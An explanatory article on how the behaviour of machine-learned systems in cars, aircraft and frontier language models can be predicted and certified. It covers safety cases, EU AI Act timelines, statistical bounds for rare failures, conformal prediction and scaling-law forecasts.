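# Predicting and certifying the behaviour of AI in high-stakes autonomous systems

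## What it means to predict an AI system and to certify it

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or a body it has accredited, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. The practice developed around machines whose designers could say in advance what the machines would do. The standard example is an aircraft's flight-control program, whose engineers know which commands it will send to the rudder because they wrote the rules that produce them. Machine learning has made it harder for engineers to predict what their systems will do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure adjusts to fit example data. Engineers choose the data and the training goal, then find out what the trained network does largely by running it. Authorities in aviation, transport, medicine and finance now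 have to decide what could replace the designer's advance knowledge of a system's behaviour, and how much of that replacement they need.

### Observed, extrapolated, derived

An engineer can hand-write a controller that brakes a car for obstacles, using a rule from school mechanics. A car moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes take effect and a constant deceleration *a* after that, needs a distance of *d = vt + v²/2a* to stop. The program measures the gap to the obstacle and brakes once the gap shrinks to *d* plus a margin. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, *d* is about 43 metres.

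Engineers can know in three ways that this controller works. They can drive the car at a dummy obstacle a thousand times and record that it stopped. That knowledge is *observed*, and it strictly covers only those thousand runs. They can also measure stopping distances at 10, 15 and 20 metres per second, fit a line through the results and read off a value for 30. That knowledge is *extrapolated*, and it depends on the fitted pattern continuing, which it does not do here. A straight line fits the three measured distances to within a metre and a half, but at 30 metres per second it predicts a stopping distance of about 73 metres, and the true distance is 90. Finally, they can work from the formula, which covers every speed. That knowledge is *derived* from stated premises.

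Derivation is the strongest of these, but it is only as reliable as its premises. On ice, where deceleration may fall to 1.5 metres per second squared, the same car needs 143 metres to stop, and the program brakes far too late. The figure of 6 for a dry road comes from measurement, not from the formula. A derivation therefore still depends on observation, but only of a few simple quantities that engineers can measure well and keep checking.

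Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the rule with a neural network, trained on recordings of good drivers, that takes in camera images and the car's speed and outputs a braking pressure. Engineers can still do the thousand runs at the dummy obstacle as easily as before. They can also still extrapolate, by plotting how the network's error falls as they add training data. But they can no longer use the derivation, because it started from the gap to the obstacle, which the network need not calculate, and nobody has a formula that picks out, from all possible arrangements of pixels, the ones that show a pedestrian.

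*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, grades the available methods similarly. Testing and simulation give no formal guarantee. Statistical verification gives a guarantee that holds with some probability. Formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, gives a real guarantee but scales poorly to large systems. It also often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as "there is a child in the road", because these typically have no analytical form.

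### Why a deterministic system can still surprise

It is tempting to locate the trouble in randomness. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that the classical approach to safety depends on predictability, which they explain as the same inputs producing the same outputs, with well-understood components. Those are two separate properties, and a trained network can have one without the other. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the braking network can be perfectly deterministic: feed it the same image and the same speed and it puts out the same pressure every time. (Chatbots usually add a random draw when they choose each word, but their developers can switch the draw off.)

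Engineers lack a way to infer from test results how a trained network will behave on untested inputs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,000 forms, so no test programme will cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The hand-written rule also has endless possible inputs, since speed varies continuously. But its stopping distance rises steadily with speed, so an engineer who has checked it at 19 and 21 metres per second has good reason to trust it at 20. Training gives no such assurance that a network will respond similarly to two images that look alike to a person. Engineers can predict a deterministic network's output exactly by running a copy of it, but only for an input they already have, and an approval has to cover future inputs too.

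A non-deterministic system can also be easy to approve. For example, if a braking system's pressure varies at random by up to two per cent, the engineer adds that two per cent to the safety margin.

### How conventional software earns approval, and where the trace breaks

Approval of conventional safety software depends on traceability. Engineers begin with a requirement for the whole product, such as that the car shall stop before any stationary obstacle at speeds up to 20 metres per second on a dry road. They break it into software requirements, such as that the program recalculates the stopping distance a hundred times a second. Programmers then write code for each software requirement, and testers write tests. An assessor can check that every requirement leads to code and a passed test, and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement, which is how the assessor finds functions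 that nobody asked for. Aviation's software standards define this scheme in the most detail.

Engineers supplement the trace with an analysis of what could go wrong. Lee and colleagues name two of the usual tools for this. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from each part's possible failures to their effects. Once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements, its justification largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle.

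A trained network breaks the trace at the step from requirement to code. Its code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, and the weights determine its behaviour. No single weight implements the requirement about dry roads, so an assessor can't trace that requirement to a particular weight, or trace a weight back to a requirement. Measures of test thoroughness fail too. In conventional software, an assessor checks whether the tests have exercised every line and branch. In a simple network, nearly every input runs through the same arithmetic, so a single test can score close to full marks and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

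The top-level requirement may also be missing. Lee and colleagues, writing mainly about large generative models, point out that developers discover what such a model can do after training it, whereas conventional engineers define what a system should do before building it. They add that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration that an assessor examined. Both problems are less serious for the braking network, because it has only one task and its maker can lock the weights.

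### Conditions of use, and the safety case

A manufacturer can state where a learned system is meant to work, even if nobody can vouch for it everywhere. The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions (place, weather, speed, users, patients) in which a system is approved to work. For the braking network, it might be paved roads, daylight, no snow, and speeds up to 20 metres per second. The domain has the same role as the premises in the derivation, except that satisfying it does not logically entail that the car stops.

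*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Some shifts occur when a car leaves its domain, for example in a snowstorm, and a temperature or visibility sensor may detect them. Shifts inside the domain are harder to detect. If electric scooters become common after the training recordings were made, the road and weather still meet the conditions of the approval, but the network receives images of shapes that were rare in its data. *Science of Safe AI* gives an extreme case from medicine, where each new patient might lie outside the training distribution. It also criticises robustness research for studying small, mathematically bounded changes to images when the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

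A manufacturer brings all this together in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Lee and colleagues describe the usual parts. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An *argument* is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. For the braking controller, the top claim would be that the car is acceptably safe in its domain. The manufacturer would split this into smaller claims: that the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared, that the controller reacts to obstacles in time, and that it hands control back to the driver when snow begins.

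Certifying a learned system depends mostly on the argument, which is the part readers most easily skip. Suppose the evidence is a thousand clean stops. For the hand-written rule, the argument is that the mechanics are correct and that the stops confirm the measured delay and deceleration. For the network, it has to be something like "the obstacles on the track were representative of obstacles on the road", which is a much larger assumption, and the thousand stops do nothing to support it. Lee and colleagues observe that makers of AI systems often argue instead that the new system does no worse than the people or programs it replaces. That comparison is worth making, but nobody formally certified most of those baselines either, so it shows relative safety and leaves open whether the level is acceptable.

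### Four routes to approval

A safety case is an argument, and certification is a decision. Who takes the decision, and when, differs between industries.

In *approval before sale*, an authority examines the design and the evidence, and the maker may not sell the product until the authority approves it. Aircraft need this approval everywhere, as do new car models in Europe. In *self-certification*, which American car makers use, the maker declares that its product meets the legal standards, and the authority checks afterwards and can order a recall. Despite its name, this is not certification in the sense used here, because no outside body decides anything before the sale. *Conformity assessment* is the usual method of European product law. The law sets essential requirements, technical standards spell them out, and the maker shows that it has met them through its own checks or, for riskier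 products, through an accredited independent body. In *continuing supervision*, the authority licenses and monitors the firm more than the product. Bank supervisors, for example, question a lender about its models for as long as the lender uses them.

These routes require different kinds of knowledge. Approval before sale relies entirely on prediction, which suits the hand-written braking rule very well. Supervision allows engineers to keep collecting observations after release, which suits a system they know mostly by watching it, though some of those observations may be accidents.

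### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest attempt so far to put AI systems through conformity assessment. It bans some practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two classes. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second covers AI systems that are products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

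The Act's high-risk rules apply differently to the two sections of Annex I. They apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices, toys and radio equipment, and makers can cover them in the product checks they already carry out. For Section B, which includes cars, civil aircraft and railways, the Act mostly relies on each sector's own legislation to adopt its requirements, according to a legal update on Mondaq. Most of the high-risk rules therefore do not apply directly to the learned braking controller, even though it is clearly a safety component.

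In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, and moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

| High-risk class | Examples | How the duties arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Credit scoring, recruitment, critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
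| Annex I, Section A products | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Directly, alongside existing product checks | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B: machinery | Industrial machines | Through amendments to the machinery regulation | Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B: other products | Cars, civil aircraft, trains | Through each sector's own law | When the sector's rules take them up |

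For machinery, the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the Act's protection as moving to the machinery rules. Once amended, those rules must include the Act's high-risk requirements and several related duties, such as monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recitals attribute the Act's delay to slow progress in setting up national authorities and to the late arrival of harmonised standards, which would define "accurate" and "robust" in testable terms. Legislators nonetheless chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their makers significantly change the design.

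### General-purpose models

All of the above assumes that a system has a stated use. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has none, and no certification regime comparable to the one for aircraft exists for it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of such models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. Meeting these duties does not mean that anyone has judged the model safe enough to release. The Act's high-risk rules can still apply to a system built on such a model. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, as reported by Mondaq, treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude them.

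Safety cases have come further here than certification, though as a voluntary practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in mid-September 2026 that the company now prepares safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully.

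In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply only to training and do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

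By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, with a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's own staff conduct the reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee their decisions. Of the four routes, this is the closest to self-certification, but it lacks a legal standard like the one a car maker must declare that it meets. An outside standard may follow. The blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

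## How much testing can show about rare failures

A thousand successful stops at a dummy obstacle support a claim about the braking network only if the test track resembled the road. Suppose for now that it did, so that each stop was a random draw from the situations the car will meet, and no stop affected another. The manufacturer can then calculate how low a failure rate those stops justify claiming. The amount of testing needed is manageable for common failures, but for the rare failures that matter most in aircraft and cars, it is usually more than anyone can carry out.

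### The 3/n bound

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the network fails in a single trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

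(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. After a thousand stops without a failure, this bound is about 3 failures per thousand. One failure among the thousand would raise it to about 4.7 per thousand.

The same formula works for hours or miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that can arise even when no part has broken, turns an acceptable rate of harmful events into a required driving distance. The standard's worked example assumes that the events occur independently and at a constant average rate.

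Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test would finish without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires first stating how plausible the various rates were before the test.

### A billion hours and 275 million miles

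Civil aviation's target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is about one in 10⁹ flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure of a single copy, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

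*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure formula to road deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

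That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers and the developer wanted to measure that rate to within 20 per cent, the test would have to run for 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. The rate would be even harder to measure for safer cars, because they would cause fewer deaths.

### Why debugging and spare copies do not close the gap

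Developers fix faults as they find them, and reliability growth models use that whole history instead of only the final version's failure-free record. They fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

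They were equally sceptical of a second remedy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. The calculated failure rate is extremely low if the versions fail independently, but engineers cannot confirm that independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that programs written by separate teams are unlikely to fail independently, because some inputs are hard and a program is more likely to fail on an input if another team's program has failed on it. The paper also treats the general problem in Bayesian terms, in which an assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them on the evidence. An assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without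 failure should give it only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours. To be highly confident that it will run for far longer without failure, the assessor has to rely mostly on beliefs held before the test.

A good development process could supply some of that belief, but not much. On Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous attempts has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding in the next. A method that has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts therefore still has a one in twelve chance of failing on the eleventh. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

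*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding prior evidence

If the conclusion depends so much on what assessors believe before the test, they need a disciplined way to state that belief. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is far more than most assessors can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few statements the assessor can defend. It then finds which starting belief consistent with those statements gives the least favourable conclusion.

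Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the 275-million-mile problem. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10 per cent is the probability that the car is barely worse than human drivers. The odds in favour of the safer car start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. A clean run of 69 million miles does that, because the safer car would almost certainly complete it and the slightly-worse-than-human car would do so a little less than half the time. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 10 per cent, the test needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

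The saving therefore depends on the grounds for the 90 per cent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. That is a reasonable basis, but the confidence still needs to be justified, and experience with such judgements is discouraging. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses that support the required accident probabilities as "so often wrong", and does not attribute this to dishonesty.

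The method also assumes that the trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, compared this usual assumption with models in which one outcome influences the next. In their example with no failures, assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. Under the other models, confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero as the record without failures grew. A very long failure-free run can be a sign of persistently easy conditions as well as of a safe system.

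They also found that coarse records can make an assessor overconfident, even one using conservative Bayesian inference. For example, a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned movement can intervene needlessly or miss a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which happened. Recovering that detail may take some work, because once the monitor has made the car brake, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

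Developers can also use the method to release a system gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a small early deployment limits the possible harm, and its safe operation supports the next, larger stage. The first passengers and bystanders still face a risk that nobody has yet measured well.

### Simulating rare events

Computers can run tests faster than real time, which helps most when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing to meet their requirement. A flight-control system, which receives ten or more inputs every second, would need more than a million years by the same calculation.

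Testers can also concentrate simulations on the dangerous cases. Ordinary random simulation takes about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability to within roughly 10 per cent. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a lorry cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 real merges, and testers make it do so in half of the simulated merges. They then count each resulting failure as 1/5,000 of a failure, because its cause is 5,000 times more common in the simulation. In general, each simulated case *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is its probability in real use and *q* its probability in the simulation.

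The correction works only if *q* covers every region where failures occur, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. If testers never simulate a failing combination of fog and low sun, the estimate leaves it out. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that poor coverage can also give a few cases very large weights, which makes the estimate vary widely between sets of runs.

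Researchers have begun to try these methods on commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a simulated test of an autonomous lorry in which another vehicle merged into its lane while noise distorted the lorry's estimate of its position. Two search methods found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none. Finding these failures helps engineers fix the lorry, but does not by itself show how often it would fail.

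*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the industry's habit of testing hand-picked dangerous scenarios. Such testing has no agreed stopping point, and even full coverage of the chosen scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown. The paper cites an older study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults and hardly improve safety. Zhao and colleagues also found no rigorous way to work out how much error a simulator's inaccuracies introduce into the estimated risk. This seems the most serious gap, since it affects every simulated result.

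### Counting milder events

Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so testers can measure their rates sooner. The human benchmark is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Under the 3/*n* bound, a fleet would need about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its injury rate is no higher, and Kalra and Paddock accept that a few million miles could be enough for such comparisons. Comparisons between robotaxi fleets and human drivers rely heavily on these milder events.

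An assessor who uses minor crashes to draw conclusions about deaths has to assume that the ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones is roughly the same for machines as for people. That assumption may be wrong, because a car that never scrapes a bumper could still, very occasionally, fail to recognise a lorry lying across the motorway.

Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, are a weaker proxy because a company can reduce their number by telling its drivers to intervene less. Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that a falling trend in disengagements may help a company plan its work but should not support a safety claim.

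Some proxies are conservative. The emergency-braking example in ISO 21448 requires that a car brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This treats every needless braking as a collision, although most would cause none. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is also lenient in one respect, because emergency braking cannot prevent all of the human collisions used as the benchmark. They reviewed the known ways to shorten road testing and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could replace it entirely.

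### Error bounds for a fixed model

Many learned systems do not need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. If a network's error rate is a few per cent, an ordinary test set can measure it well. The standard tool is the *Hoeffding bound*. For a fixed model and *n* independent test samples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. If the braking network misjudges 2 per cent of 10,000 fresh images, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is below 3.2 per cent. The bound holds whatever the network's size or internal workings, which makes it attractive for systems that nobody fully understands.

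This guarantee involves two probabilities, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains for a wider family of such guarantees. One is the error rate itself. The other is the chance that the test samples were unrepresentative, in which case the stated limit on the error rate may be wrong.

The bound applies only to a version fixed before testing. If engineers test 100 versions on the same images and keep the best, part of its good score is luck. Allowing for all 100 attempts raises the added term to about 2 percentage points. That term shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so the bound is poorly suited to very rare failures. After ten thousand tests without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2 per cent by Hoeffding's bound and 0.03 per cent by the 3/*n* bound.

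### Conformal prediction

An error rate describes the model as a whole, but a controller acts on one image at a time. *Conformal prediction* can add a margin to each output of any trained model.

Suppose the network estimates the distance to an obstacle. Engineers take 99 images that they did not use in training, measure the true distances with a laser, and record the size of the network's error on each. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, say 2.1 metres. The system then reports each new estimate as a range, plus or minus 2.1 metres. A cautious controller would brake as if the obstacle were at the near end of that range.

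If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, the range is guaranteed to contain the true distance with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is because the new image's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together, so it has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the 95 smallest. For coverage of 1 − α with *n* set-aside cases, engineers take the error ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. When a network chooses between labels, they score how badly each label fits and output every label whose score is below the threshold.

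This coverage is an average over cases. If 95 per cent of images show daylight and 5 per cent show dusk, the ranges could contain the true distance 97 per cent of the time by day and only 57 per cent at dusk, and the overall figure would still be 95 per cent. The coverage is also an average over the possible choices of the 99 images, so an unlucky selection may give coverage below 95 per cent.

The ranking argument fails under distribution shift. In fog, the network's errors may be much larger than any of the 99, so a new error no longer has an equal chance of taking each place in the ranking. The system still adds 2.1 metres. Engineers can reweight the set-aside images if they know how much more common each kind of case has become, but they cannot do this for a kind of case they never collected.

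This method also needs a very large amount of data to show that failures are very rare. With 99 errors, it cannot give a useful range for coverage above 99 per cent. To promise at most one miss in a billion, engineers would need about a billion set-aside images.

### After a software update

These calculations apply to one version of a system. When the manufacturer retrains the network, the new version may lose old failures and gain new ones, and the clean record covers only the old version. Discarding that record seems wasteful, but applying it to the new version requires some reason to think that the new version is no worse.

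Zhao and colleagues calculated in 2020 how many more miles a self-driving car must be tested for after an update, depending on how sure the assessor is that the update made nothing worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the update made nothing worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

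The last figure follows from the assessor's starting beliefs, though it looks absurd. The assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version was a hundred times safer than a human, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with independent evidence that the new version is also a hundred times safer than a human could get a better result by assessing it from scratch.

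Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes in the operating environment, unless an assessor extends the model to cover the change. This limit matters most for systems that developers retrain often. *Science of Safe AI* says that medicine, where new patient data keep arriving, lacks statistical tools that would allow retraining while keeping evaluation rigorous.

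## Predicting model performance from scaling laws

A retrained braking network has almost no record of its own, so its maker would like to predict how well it will perform before testing it. Developers of large language models want this even more, because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. They use *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's average performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it ("compute"). This is extrapolation, like extending the straight line through three stopping distances, but scaling laws have held over a far wider range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that range at six orders of magnitude of model size, and cautions that scaling laws are empirical regularities that may break down beyond the range observed so far.

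### The loss formula

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *q* over a body of text, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with the formula

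*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "she bought a". *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss due to limited training. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

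To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

At a loss of 1.94, the model typically assigns a probability of about 14 per cent to the correct next token. Doubling the number of parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.02.

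*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The new fit gave *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which put Chinchilla's loss at 1.97. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published constants made the fit worse. Uncertainty ranges as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

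A difference of 0.03 is small, but it grows with extrapolation. For a model ten times larger than Chinchilla, trained on ten times the data, the original constants give a loss of 1.81 and the new ones give 1.89. The new value of *E* is 1.82, so if the re-fit is right, no model of any size could reach the 1.81 that the original constants predict. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in the formula itself. The formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted models and the predicted one widens.

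### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is final loss and *C* is compute, to smaller models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, the company predicted with high accuracy the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data.

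OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict part of GPT-4's result on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. For each group it extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, and it registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The published chart shows a close match for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that its predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

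OpenAI made this forecast in advance, but its scope was narrow. The method only works on problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, so it cannot predict abilities they lack. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit. On one task, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, performance had fallen as earlier models got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

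### Why task success is harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, while task success often depends on getting a whole answer right. If a model adding two numbers gets each of the sum's five digits right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct sums rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When only whole sums are scored, the weakest model appears to have almost no ability, and performance then appears to improve steeply.

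*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a different complication in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models place on wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40 per cent scores a point if three wrong options have 20 per cent each, but scores nothing if one wrong option has 45 per cent. The correct option's probability is the same in both cases, so forecasting it alone is not enough to predict the score.

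The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of data have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size or design. A developer who adds more code to the mix therefore needs a new curve relating loss to ability.

After the main training, developers adjust the model using example instructions and people's preferences between answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this *post-training* can shift task results substantially without changing the compute of the main run. Users can also improve results by spending more computing power on each answer, which likewise leaves *N* and *D* unchanged. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time reaches 68 per cent if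 it takes a majority vote over five independent answers.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), nobody had tried the earlier forecasting methods on harder reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

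### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper concludes that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a developer could train a slightly larger model that has a dangerous skill and have no warning of it beforehand.

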